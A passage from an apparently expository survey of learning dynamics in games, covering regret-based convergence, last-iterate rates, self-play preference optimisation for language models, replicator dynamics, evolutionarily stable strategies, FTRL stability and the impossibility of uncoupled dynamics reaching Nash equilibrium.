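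For finite zero-sum games the general argument uses regret, the difference between what a player would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight and what it did earn. Add the regrets of both players over T rounds. The payoffs they actually received cancel, because one player's gain is the other's loss. What remains is T times the gap of the average strategies, meaning the total that the two players could gain by deviating from them. So

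gap of the averages = (regret of player 1 + regret of player 2)/T.

Standard learning rules keep regret over T rounds below a multiple of √T against any opponent, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends the identity linking regret to this gap, whose two-player form goes back to 1999, to zero-sum games on networks of players. The identity does not constrain the strategies in any one round, which can keep circling, as replicator dynamics do in finite games.

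The difference between the average strategy and the final one matters when someone has to use the result. A player in matching pennies who shows heads 90% of the time one week and 10% the next averages 50%, which is the equilibrium strategy, but loses to anyone who notices the pattern. Developers normally deploy the last iterate, which is the strategy at the end of training. Playing the average is easy when the strategy is a table of probabilities, but Fiegel and colleagues point out that nobody knows a simple way to average policies represented by neural networks. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not in general average their behaviour. Keeping every past model and choosing one at random for each use would work in principle, but it would take too much storage and computation for large models.

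Cai and colleagues turned convergence of the average strategies into convergence of the last strategies played. Each player runs an ordinary learning rule privately but plays the running average of its outputs, so the last strategies played are themselves averages. The private rule requires the payoffs against the opponent's latest private strategy, which the opponent never plays. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, a player can recover these payoffs after round t by taking t times the payoffs against the opponent's current average and subtracting t − 1 times the payoffs against the previous average. Applied to an optimistic rule, this method gives a gap of order (log d)/T after T rounds, where d is the number of actions. Earlier rules with the same dependence on T had constants that grew like a power of d.

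### How fast the last iterate can converge

The fast convergence of extragradient on xy depends on the strength of the interaction. On the game 0.01xy with η = 0.1, the squared distance falls by only about a millionth of its value per step, and halving the distance takes about 1.4 million steps. Over all games, the best guaranteed rate for the last iterate of extragradient and of optimistic gradient steps is 1/√T. The last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights, a version of the optimistic update that multiplies probabilities, can converge arbitrarily slowly even with two actions per player. Adding a pull towards a fixed anchor that weakens over time improves the rate of the gradient methods to 1/T, the best possible for methods that use only gradients on the wider class of smooth min-max problems. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*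 (2026), the best rate for bilinear games is not fully understood and may be faster than 1/T.

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, obtain last-iterate convergence without a penalty or a look-ahead step by using the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, the continuous-time relative of Nash's map T. In matching pennies, the linear approximation of these dynamics at the fair coins is the same pure rotation as gradient play, but higher-order terms pull the players toward equilibrium. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2025), in *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry*, show that unequal memory can also produce convergence. In their setting, one player conditions its action on the opponent's previous action, while the opponent has no memory. They found a family of functions that measure how well the first player exploits the opponent, and these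 functions increase whenever the opponent is away from its equilibrium strategy. Once the first player exploits the opponent well enough, the distance to equilibrium falls. In matching pennies, they prove convergence from every start. Earlier work found that players with equal memory diverge.

All the rates above assume that each player learns what each of its actions would have earned. Often a player sees only the payoff of the action it took, which is called bandit feedback. In this setting, when neither player observes the other's actions, the gap of the averages can shrink like T^(−1/2), but Fiegel and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square gap of the last iterate cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.01 and 0.1 after 10,000 rounds.

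Players who see only their own payoffs converge slowly because each player is indifferent between the actions it uses at a mixed Nash equilibrium. The closer one player comes to its equilibrium strategy, the less the other can learn from its own payoffs about which action is better. Suppose player 2 is at distance δ from its equilibrium strategy, and player 1 has to detect a difference of size ε between two possible games. Each round supplies information of order (δε)², so T rounds suffice only if Tδ²ε² is at least of order 1. This lets ε shrink like T^(−1/2) if δ stays large, but when both players' strategies must converge, δ has to shrink along with ε, and the best possible rate is T^(−1/4). Fiegel and colleagues give rules that reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. A player who also sees the opponent's actions can avoid this limit by estimating every entry of the payoff table, and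 *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves T^(−1/2) for the last iterate in that setting.

### Language models that play against themselves

Developers usually train language models on human preferences by fitting a score to each response and training the model to obtain high scores. This assumes that preferences are transitive, but a population can prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if no individual does. Some methods instead treat training as a zero-sum game in which the actions are responses and a player's payoff is the share of people who prefer its response to the opponent's. At a Nash equilibrium, the model's policy wins at least half the time against any other. When preferences are cyclic, the game is rock-paper-scissors, and plain self-play circles.

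*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applies the extragradient method with a penalty of strength β for departing from a reference model. Because the two players are symmetric, one model can play both sides. It takes a trial step against itself, then a real step against the trial version. In the tabular case, where every response has its own parameter, the model converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. The relative entropy between that equilibrium and the model is multiplied by at most 1 − ηβ at each step, where η is the step size. Making β proportional to ε brings the model within ε of an equilibrium of the original game, in a number of steps that grows like 1/ε.

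The experiment used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and a second model trained on preference data replaced the human judges. The method's best checkpoint won 77.4% of comparisons against the starting model, while the best checkpoint from five other methods won 72.9%. Against MPO, its closest rival, the method won between 50.6% and 53.1%. MPO did slightly worse than another method, Nash-MD, against the starting model but beat it directly, so the judge's preferences were not transitive. The experiment covers one small model and one test set, and the convergence proof does not extend to neural networks.

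Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, remove the penalty and the bias it causes. They show that, after an initial phase of oscillation, the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium of the original preference game, at a rate that depends on the game. The proof assumes an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. At such an equilibrium, every response must win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. The assumption therefore fails if even one response wins less than half, as would many of the meaningless texts a language model can produce.

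Both analyses treat the preference table as fixed. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that the table is unknown in practice, and that learning its entries takes costly comparisons that the learner must choose. Self-play can also fail before learning starts. GRPO, a common training method, compares each output's reward with its group's average. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that if one output plays both roles of a zero-sum game within a group, its two rewards cancel exactly and the game contributes no gradient. Every policy is then an equilibrium of the training rule, whether or not it is a Nash equilibrium of the game. Using separate copies of the model for the two roles avoids the problem.

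### Noise

Real learners estimate their gradients from samples, which introduces noise. In *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) add random shocks of size σ to gradient play in continuous time. In the game xy, the rotation does not change the squared distance to the equilibrium, so the noise alone makes its average grow by 2σ² per unit of time. Chance sometimes brings the players closer to the equilibrium, but the expected time until they are closer than they started is infinite, and their position has no long-run distribution.

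If each player's own cost is curved, as when player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises (x² − y²)/2, the mean squared distance from the equilibrium settles at σ². The players keep moving, but their position follows a normal distribution centred on the equilibrium.

Lotidis and colleagues prove that this contrast is general and depends on the sum in Rosen's condition with equal weights. In games where the sum is zero for every pair of states x and z, which include bilinear zero-sum games, noisy learners drift away from any equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space. In strongly monotone games, where the sum is at least μ|x − z|² for some μ > 0, learners spend most of their time near the unique equilibrium, at a distance that scales with the noise. The results cover a family of learning rules that includes gradient play. With a constant step size and unbounded strategies, the average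 distance from equilibrium in the first kind of game still tends to infinity. In their simulations with bounded strategies, play drifted to the edges of the strategy space.

The penalty from earlier turns xy into a strongly monotone game, and the same calculation then gives a mean squared distance of σ²/μ from the penalised equilibrium. A stronger penalty keeps the players closer to that equilibrium but moves it further from the true one. In the game (x − 1)(y − 1) with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the players' root-mean-square distance from the penalised equilibrium is about 0.32, and that equilibrium is 0.14 from the true one. Doubling μ reduces the first distance to 0.22 and raises the second to 0.28.

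Extragradient also keeps players with noisy gradients from drifting away in the game xy, but smaller steps do not bring them closer to the equilibrium at the origin. If every gradient measurement has an independent error with mean square s², the mean squared distance from the origin settles at s²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), which is close to s² for any small step size η. A smaller step adds less noise, but it weakens the pull towards the origin by the same proportion.

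## Which equilibria of a finite game are stable under replicator dynamics and regularised learning?

Follow the regularised leader (FTRL) is a family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. When separate learners play each other under these rules, the asymptotically stable Nash equilibria are the strict ones, which are always pure. Matching pennies has only a mixed Nash equilibrium, and simple learners circle it. By contrast, a population that plays against itself can also settle on a mixed equilibrium.

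### Replicator dynamics in one population

Suppose the members of a large population meet at random in pairs and play a symmetric game, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses action i, and let A be the payoff matrix, with the payoff of action i against action j in row i and column j. Action i then earns (Ax)ᵢ on average, and the population as a whole earns xᵀAx. Replicator dynamics are

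xᵢ′ = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx).

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced this equation in 1978 as a model of natural selection, with payoffs representing reproductive success. *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (Sandholm, 2010) describes how it also arises from imitation. Each player occasionally looks at another player chosen at random and, if that player's action earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. With two actions, x₁ then changes at the rate x₁x₂ times the payoff difference, which is the replicator equation. An action that nobody uses never appears, because there is nobody to copy it from.

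In the simplest coordination game, a player earns 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. If a share x of the population uses the first action, that action earns x and the second earns 1 − x, so

x′ = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

This is the equation for Nash's coordination game, slowed by a factor of eleven. The slope of the right-hand side is ½ at x = ½ and −1 at 0 and 1, so both pure states are asymptotically stable and the even mixture, which separates their basins of attraction, is unstable. A population that starts with 51% playing the first action has 97% playing it after ten units of time.

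The boundary between the basins of attraction need not lie at one half. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) discusses the Stag Hunt, in which a player can hunt hare, which always succeeds, or stag, which succeeds only if both players choose it. If a hare is worth 3 and a successful stag hunt is worth 4 to each player, the share y of stag hunters follows the replicator dynamics y′ = y(1 − y)(4y − 3). Everyone would be better off if everyone hunted stag, but a population that starts with fewer than three quarters stag hunters ends up hunting hare.

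The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory links these dynamics to Nash equilibrium. In the version in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), every Nash equilibrium is an equilibrium of the replicator dynamics, and every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Conversely, every Lyapunov stable equilibrium of the dynamics is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the limit of any convergent trajectory that starts with all actions in use.

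Under replicator dynamics, a rare action grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. At a strict Nash equilibrium, every other action earns less than the average, so all of them die out. If some unused action earns more than the average, the equilibrium of the dynamics is unstable. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a population of cooperators is an equilibrium of the dynamics, but a few defectors are enough to drive it away from cooperation. The converses are false, since a stable equilibrium need not be strict and a Nash equilibrium need not be stable. For example, the even mixture in the coordination game is an unstable Nash equilibrium.

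### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Some mixtures are asymptotically stable too. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price asked which strategies a small group of mutants cannot displace. Suppose everyone plays a strategy p, pure or mixed, until a small share ε of the population switches to another strategy y. Then p is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every such y, players of p earn more than players of y whenever ε is small enough.

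Since almost all opponents still play p, payoffs against p matter most, and payoffs against y only break ties. The definition therefore amounts to two conditions:

- pᵀAp ≥ yᵀAp for every y, so p is a best reply to itself;
- if yᵀAp = pᵀAp and y differs from p, then pᵀAy > yᵀAy.

Maynard Smith's best-known example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource. Each can display or escalate. Let the resource be worth 2 and an injury cost 4. Two animals that display get 1 each on average. An animal that escalates against one that displays gets 2, and the other gets 0. If both escalate, each is equally likely to win the resource or be injured, so each gets −1 on average. When a share x of the population escalates, escalating earns 2 − 3x and displaying earns 1 − x, so

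x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

This is the coordination equation with the sign reversed. Each action does better the rarer it is, so this is an anti-coordination game, and the even mixture attracts every starting point except 0 and 1. The mixture is also an ESS. It earns −½ against mutants that always escalate, which earn −1 against each other, and 1.5 against mutants that always display, which earn 1 against each other.

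To prove that an ESS p is always asymptotically stable, we can use the relative entropy between p and the population state x as a Lyapunov function:

V(x) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the actions that p uses. V is zero at x = p and positive everywhere else. Under replicator dynamics xᵢ′/xᵢ is the payoff advantage of action i, so

V′ = −Σ pᵢ xᵢ′/xᵢ = −(pᵀAx − xᵀAx).

The bracket is the payoff of p minus the population's average payoff when the population is at x. Every state x close to p is a mixture of p with a small share of some other strategy y. By the definition of an ESS, p has a higher payoff than y at x, so it also has a higher payoff than the population average, which is a weighted average of the two. V therefore decreases at every state near p except p itself, so p is asymptotically stable.

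The inequality pᵀAx > xᵀAx is the variational stability condition from the section on gradient play, written with payoffs instead of costs. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that it holds near p if and only if p is an ESS. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) proves that, when p uses every action, V is a local Lyapunov function if and only if p is an ESS.

If p uses every action, every strategy does equally well against p, so the tie-breaking condition applies to all strategies. V therefore decreases at every state other than p where all actions are in use. An ESS that uses every action attracts every trajectory that starts with all actions present, and it is the game's only symmetric Nash equilibrium.

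Rock-paper-scissors shows what happens when this condition starts to fail. Let a win be worth w, a loss −l and a draw 0. The only symmetric Nash equilibrium is p = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the formula above reduces to

V′ = −½(w − l)|x − p|².

If a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, p is an ESS and attracts every initial population that contains all three actions. If the two amounts are equal, V is constant and the population circles p. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, V rises and the population spirals out towards the edge of the state space.

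Evolutionary stability also implies asymptotic stability under several other rules. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016) uses relative entropy to show this for a discrete-time version of replicator dynamics, which multiplies each share by an exponential of its payoff and then rescales the shares. Stability depends on the step size η. In the Hawk-Dove game above, each step multiplies a small error in x by about 1 − η/2, so the even mixture is unstable for η above 4.

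Sandholm's 2010 paper proves that every regular ESS is asymptotically stable under the best response dynamics, in which players who revise their choice switch to the best action, and under a class of rules that includes the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. For linear payoffs, an ESS is regular if every unused action earns strictly less than the actions in use.

### A stable mixture that mutants can invade

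With two actions, an equilibrium of the replicator dynamics is asymptotically stable if and only if it is an ESS. With three, this is no longer true, as a game that Christopher Zeeman published in 1980 demonstrates. Its payoff matrix has rows

(0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5), (−1, 3, 0).

Every action earns ⅔ against the even mixture p = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so p is a Nash equilibrium. The Jacobian of the replicator dynamics at p has eigenvalues of about −0.33 ± 0.47i, so p is asymptotically stable. However, p is not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Mutants who always play the first action also earn ⅔ against p, but they earn 0 against each other, while p earns −4/3 against them. They therefore do better than p however small their share of the population.

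If the population starts slightly displaced from p toward the first action, its relative entropy from p rises at first. The shares of the other actions then change, and the state spirals back to p. An ESS requires every deviation to be unprofitable immediately, but asymptotic stability allows the state to move away from p before returning. No ESS can use all three actions in this game, because the first action is a strict Nash equilibrium (the other two earn −3 and −1 against it) and so has its own basin of attraction.

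An equilibrium can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a family of three-action games with a parameter α, in which the mixed equilibrium is an ESS for α between −16 and 3.5, remains asymptotically stable up to 6.5, and is unstable from there to 14.

Being an ESS and being asymptotically stable under replicator dynamics are equivalent in games where both players always receive the same payoff. They are also equivalent in general if asymptotic stability must hold in populations whose individuals can play mixed strategies, with replicator dynamics acting on the shares of the different strategy types. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that p is an ESS exactly when the population's average strategy converges back to p from nearby, whatever types are present, as long as some mixture of the types equals p.

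### One population or two

Now suppose that every Hawk-Dove contest is between an owner from one population and an intruder from another. Let x be the share of owners who escalate and y the share of intruders who do. The payoffs have not changed, but each population now responds to the other:

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y), y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

At x = y = ½ the Jacobian has rows (0, −½) and (−½, 0) and eigenvalues −½ and ½, so the even mixture is a strict saddle. If x and y are exactly equal, each follows the one-population equation and the mixture attracts them. If y = 1 − x, the first equation becomes x′ = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), which is the coordination equation. With 51% of owners and 49% of intruders escalating at the start, the shares are 97% and 3% after ten units of time. The populations converge to a strict Nash equilibrium in which owners always escalate and intruders always display.

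In a single population, escalating becomes less profitable as more members escalate. With two populations, a population's mix has no effect on its own payoffs, so nothing corrects its error directly. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) generalises the one-population effect to games in which any change in behaviour makes the newly chosen actions less attractive relative to the abandoned ones. A game is strictly stable if, for every possible change in behaviour, the change in each action's share times the resulting change in its payoff, summed over all actions, is negative.

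When two populations interact only with each other, every term in the sum is the product of a change in one population and a change in the other. Reversing only one population's change reverses the sign of the sum, so the sum cannot be negative for every change. At best it is always zero, as in zero-sum games. No game without interaction inside a population is therefore strictly stable. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that, as a consequence, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable under replicator dynamics with two or more populations if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

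Even in a single population, no mixed strategy is an ESS when players know their roles, for example when chance decides who is the owner and a strategy can prescribe one action for owners and another for intruders. In learning, separate learners correspond to separate populations. A learner that trains only against a copy of itself corresponds to one population, so it can settle at a mixture that two separate learners would move away from.

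### Follow the regularised leader

In FTRL, each player keeps a score for every action, namely the total payoff that the action would have earned so far. If v_α(x) is the payoff of action α when the players' strategies are x, the score y_α changes at the rate

y_α′ = v_α(x).

The player then chooses the mixed strategy that maximises Σ y_α x_α − h(x), where the sum runs over the player's own actions and h is a convex penalty. Without the penalty, the player would put all probability on the leader, the action with the highest score. The penalty spreads the probability over other actions and makes it change smoothly as the scores change.

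If h is the negative entropy, Σ x_α ln x_α, the solution is to play each action with probability proportional to e^(y_α). The difference between two scores then equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Differentiating gives

x_α′/x_α − x_β′/x_β = v_α − v_β,

and averaging over β with weights x_β gives the replicator equation, with one population per player. With half the squared length of x as the penalty, the player instead uses the probability distribution closest to the scores. This version can drop an action completely in finite time and bring it back later, whereas the entropy version never reaches probability zero.

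FTRL is attractive to an individual learner because, in continuous time, a player's regret never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest values of h, whatever the other players do. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) restates this bound, which is ln d for the entropy penalty with d actions.

Low regret does not make the players converge to a Nash equilibrium. The main result is that a Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable under FTRL if and only if it is strict. Earlier work had proved that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. Near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action earns at least c more than any other action, for some c > 0, so its lead in score grows by at least c per unit of time. With the entropy penalty, the probability of every other action then falls at least as fast as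 e^(−ct).

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, proved the converse, that only strict Nash equilibria are asymptotically stable. They assume that at every Nash equilibrium the unused actions earn strictly less than those in use, which is true in almost all games. The assumption fails in Nash's example of an unstable equilibrium, where each player earns 1 if both choose the first action and 0 otherwise, and both choose the second. That equilibrium is still unstable under replicator dynamics. If p and q are the players' probabilities of choosing the first action, then p′ = p(1 − p)q and q′ = q(1 − q)p, so both probabilities grow whenever they start strictly between 0 and 1.

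### Why volume rules out fully mixed equilibria

The proof looks at the scores rather than the strategies. Adding the same number to all of a player's scores doesn't change the player's choice, so only score differences matter. In matching pennies, let z₁ and z₂ be the two players' leads of heads over tails. With the entropy penalty, player 1 shows heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z₁)), player 2 does so with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z₂)), and

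z₁′ = 2(2q − 1), z₂′ = −2(2p − 1).

The rate of change of z₁ depends only on z₂, and that of z₂ only on z₁. The Jacobian's diagonal entries are therefore zero at every state, so its trace, the rate at which the flow expands areas, is also zero. The flow may stretch and bend a set of starting points, but it preserves the set's area.

Flokas and colleagues show that volume stays constant in this way in every finite game and for every penalty. The proof relies only on the fact that the payoffs of a player's actions depend on what the others do and not on the player's own mix. The one-population Hawk-Dove game lacks this property because z′ = 1 − 2x depends on z itself, so the flow can contract towards the mixture.

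Suppose a fully mixed Nash equilibrium were asymptotically stable. Every fully mixed profile corresponds to exactly one point in the space of score differences, so the equilibrium corresponds to some point z*. There would then be a ball around z* and a single time after which every trajectory starting in the ball was within half the ball's radius of z*. The flow would have mapped the ball into a smaller ball, which is impossible.

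Flokas and colleagues derive the contradiction from Poincaré's recurrence theorem. If a flow preserves volume and its trajectories remain in a bounded region, almost all of them return arbitrarily close to their starting points infinitely often, so they cannot converge to a different point. The same reasoning rules out any asymptotically stable closed set that consists only of fully mixed profiles.

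The argument does not apply to pure equilibria because they correspond to infinite score differences. A set of starting points can keep its volume as it moves towards infinity, and the strategies still converge. For example, score differences between 5 and 6 correspond to probabilities between 0.9933 and 0.9975, while differences between 10 and 11, an interval of the same length, correspond to probabilities between 0.99995 and 0.99998.

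Partially mixed equilibria, where at least one player randomises but some actions have probability zero, are not asymptotically stable either. With the entropy penalty, an action that starts with probability zero keeps it, so we can delete all the actions that the equilibrium doesn't use. The equilibrium is fully mixed in the smaller game, so it is not asymptotically stable there, and hence not in the original game. With a penalty like the squared length, Flokas and colleagues show that trajectories near an asymptotically stable equilibrium would drop the unused actions within a fixed finite time. The players would then be in the smaller game, which is a contradiction because the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable there.

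A game without a strict Nash equilibrium therefore has no asymptotically stable Nash equilibrium under these rules, apart from the exceptional games the theorem excludes. A mixed equilibrium can be neutrally stable, as in matching pennies. Larger sets of states can also be asymptotically stable, but Flokas and colleagues prove that, for penalties like the entropy, every such set contains at least one pure profile.

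### Noisy and missing payoffs

The theorem assumes continuous time and players who know each action's exact expected payoff. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) replace continuous time with rounds and exact payoffs with estimates. In round n, a player adds γₙ times the estimate of each action's payoff to that action's score, where the step size γₙ shrinks over time.

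The estimates can come from two kinds of feedback. A driver with a navigation app can look up the travel time of every route, given what the other drivers did. A bidder in an online auction usually has only bandit feedback, the payoff of its own bid. Such a player can estimate the payoff of its chosen action by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of choosing that action, and set the estimates for all other actions to zero. These estimates are right on average but can be huge when the chosen action had a tiny probability. To limit this, the player chooses uniformly at random with a small probability εₙ. The step sizes γₙ and exploration rates εₙ have to shrink at compatible speeds, and γₙ = 1/n with εₙ = 1/√n meets the conditions.

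A run of misleading payoffs can push the players away from any equilibrium, so Giannou and colleagues use a probabilistic definition. For any probability below 1, players who start close enough must stay near the equilibrium and converge to it with at least that probability. Under this definition, too, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if and only if it is strict. The same equilibria are therefore stable with both kinds of feedback, even though one gives players less information about their payoffs.

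A process that jumps at random need not preserve volume, so the proof that mixed equilibria are unstable relies on the noise instead of the volume argument. At the mixed Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, heads and tails both earn 0 on average, but in any single round one earns 1 and the other −1. The estimates therefore push the two scores apart even when the players start at the equilibrium. For strict equilibria, the difficulty is in proving stability, which requires showing that the accumulated errors rarely grow large enough to overturn the equilibrium action's lead.

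### Sets that no better reply leaves

Many games have no strict Nash equilibrium, but players can still end up in a predictable part of the strategy space. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, determine which parts these can be. Given a subset of actions for each player, the span of these subsets is the set of all mixed profiles that use only those actions. The span is closed under better replies if, at every profile in it, any player who switches to an action outside their subset does worse.

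Suppose each player in matching pennies has a third action, "cooperate". If both players cooperate, each gets 1, and if only one does, each loses 2. Mutual cooperation is a strict Nash equilibrium, and a strict equilibrium is a span with one action per player that is closed under better replies. The span of heads and tails is also closed, because against heads or tails, cooperating earns −2 while heads and tails earn at least −1. No smaller span inside it is closed, since whichever sides the players show, the loser gains by switching.

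Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that a span is stable and attracting under regularised learning if and only if it is closed under better replies. In the example, players who start close to heads and tails will therefore, with high probability, stop cooperating altogether. The theorem does not determine how they then choose between heads and tails, and plain learners do not settle on the even mixture.

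The result covers noisy payoffs, bandit feedback and optimistic updates. With the entropy penalty, the probability of playing an action outside the span falls to 0 geometrically, while methods based on the squared length reach the span after a finite number of rounds.

Boone and Mertikopoulos also prove that, from every starting point, the set of profiles that play keeps approaching is "resilient" with probability 1. This means that for every unilateral deviation, the set contains a profile against which that deviation is unprofitable. Resilience is a much weaker requirement. To illustrate how little such general guarantees rule out, they give a known example in which players have negative regret at all times while using only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that some other strategy beats whatever the opponents do.

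### Random payoff shocks

Cauvin and colleagues study persistent noise in continuous time. They add random shocks to the rate at which each score changes, so the scores follow the accumulated payoffs plus a continuous random walk. The shocks may depend on the current strategies and may affect several players at once, as when one coin toss determines two players' payoffs. The penalty must be an entropy-type penalty, which keeps every action's probability above zero.

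In every game and at every noise level considered, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. A player with two equally good actions shows why, since the lead of one action over the other is a pure random walk. If the variance of this lead grows by 1 per unit of time and the player starts with even odds, then with the entropy penalty one action reaches a probability of 99% when its lead is ln 99 ≈ 4.6. This takes 4.6² ≈ 21 units of time on average.

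The theorem guarantees only that the player returns close to some pure strategy infinitely often, possibly a different one each time. If play converges, the limit is a pure Nash equilibrium, so play never converges in a game without one. As in the noiseless case, a span is stable and attracting exactly when it is closed under better replies, and a single profile is stable and attracting exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

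In matching pennies and similar games, players without noise circle the mixed equilibrium at a constant relative entropy from it. Random shocks make them drift outwards on average. They leave any closed region of fully mixed profiles in finite time, and their expected time to return is infinite. Noisy gradient play in the game with payoff xy also drifts outwards.

These conclusions depend on how the noise enters. Cauvin and colleagues note that the match between strict equilibria and stability fails in earlier stochastic models by Dean Foster and Peyton Young and by Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris. For example, suppose the number of people using action i grows at a rate equal to its payoff plus a random term with variance σᵢ² per unit of time. Over a long period, the typical growth rate is the payoff minus σᵢ²/2, because a population that halves and then gains 50% ends up smaller than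 it started. If the first action always earns 1 more than the second but has σ₁² = 3, and the second has no noise, the first action dies out, even though everyone using it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Under FTRL, the same shocks enter the scores and average out, so the first action takes over.

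## Can another learning rule make mixed equilibria stable?

Only strict Nash equilibria are asymptotically stable under regularised learning, but this result covers only one family of learning rules. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether some other rule could bring players to the Nash equilibrium of every game. They found that the obstacle is that players don't know each other's payoffs.

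Players could compute a Nash equilibrium x̄ and follow x′ = x̄ − x, which converges to x̄ from every starting point, but computing x̄ requires everybody's payoffs. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's update depends only on the current strategies and that player's own payoff function. Gradient play, replicator dynamics and FTRL are all uncoupled.

Hart and Mas-Colell consider smooth uncoupled rules of the form xᵢ′ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ), where uᵢ is player i's payoff function. They require only that, in a family of games with one Nash equilibrium each, every trajectory converges to that equilibrium and every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a negative real part. Players need not improve their payoffs or behave sensibly in any other way.

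### Three players who want to mismatch

Three players sit in a circle, and each has two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Player i earns aᵢ if they play the first action and the next player plays the second, 1 if they play the second and the next player plays the first, and 0 if the two actions match. Each aᵢ is close to 1.

Three players in a circle with two actions each cannot all mismatch the next player, so there is no pure Nash equilibrium. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player randomises so that the previous player is indifferent between their two actions. If xᵢ is the probability that player i plays their first action, player 3 is indifferent when a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, which gives x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃). Player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on a₃, which appears only in player 3's payoffs.

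In the game with a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1, every player uses probability ½ at equilibrium. Changing a₃ to 1.1 moves the equilibrium to x₁ ≈ 0.524 and leaves x₂ and x₃ at ½. An uncoupled rule gives player 1 the same F₁ in both games because player 1's payoff function has not changed, and F₁ must be zero at the new equilibrium. The same holds for every a₃ close to 1. So when x₂ = x₃ = ½, F₁ is zero for every x₁ close to ½, and its derivative with respect to x₁ is zero there.

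The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. All diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, explain that this happens because players cannot distinguish their own game from nearby games whose equilibria assign them different strategies. They therefore have to stay put at all of those strategies, and nothing corrects their own errors.

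Varying a₂ as well shows that F₁ does not change with x₃ either. Each row of the Jacobian then has at most one nonzero entry, and every eigenvalue λ satisfies λ³ = cde, where c, d and e are those three entries. If cde is not zero, at least one of its three cube roots has a positive real part. Under replicator dynamics, all three entries are −0.5 and the eigenvalues are −0.5 and about 0.25 ± 0.43i, so play spirals away from the equilibrium.

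Hart and Mas-Colell also give a two-player example, in which each player picks a point in a disc. Near the centre, each wants to be twice as far out as the other, in the same direction. Further out, the preferred point is also rotated, which removes all other equilibria. The centre is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict. If both players move straight towards their preferred points, the rule near the centre is x₁′ = 2x₂ − x₁ and x₂′ = 2x₁ − x₂, so any displacement the players share grows like eᵗ. They prove that every smooth uncoupled rule fails here or in some nearby game. Strictness doesn't protect the equilibrium as it would in a finite game, because with a continuum of actions a small deviation barely lowers a player's payoff.

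The impossibility holds even if a rule only has to work for games arbitrarily close to either game. It does not apply to some special families, including two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players' actions. Hart and Mas-Colell contrast their result with an older one, which says that players are at a Nash equilibrium if they know one another's strategies and their own payoffs, and play best replies. Their result shows that the same information does not guarantee that players will reach a Nash equilibrium. A separate theorem, proved with topology, shows that in some games even rules that use everybody's payoffs must fail to reach Nash equilibrium from some starting points.

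### The index of an equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell require one rule to work in every game. A weaker requirement is that, for a given game and equilibrium, some reasonable rule makes the equilibrium asymptotically stable. For a single population playing a symmetric game, *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (Du, 2026) shows that whether such a rule exists almost always depends on a single sign.

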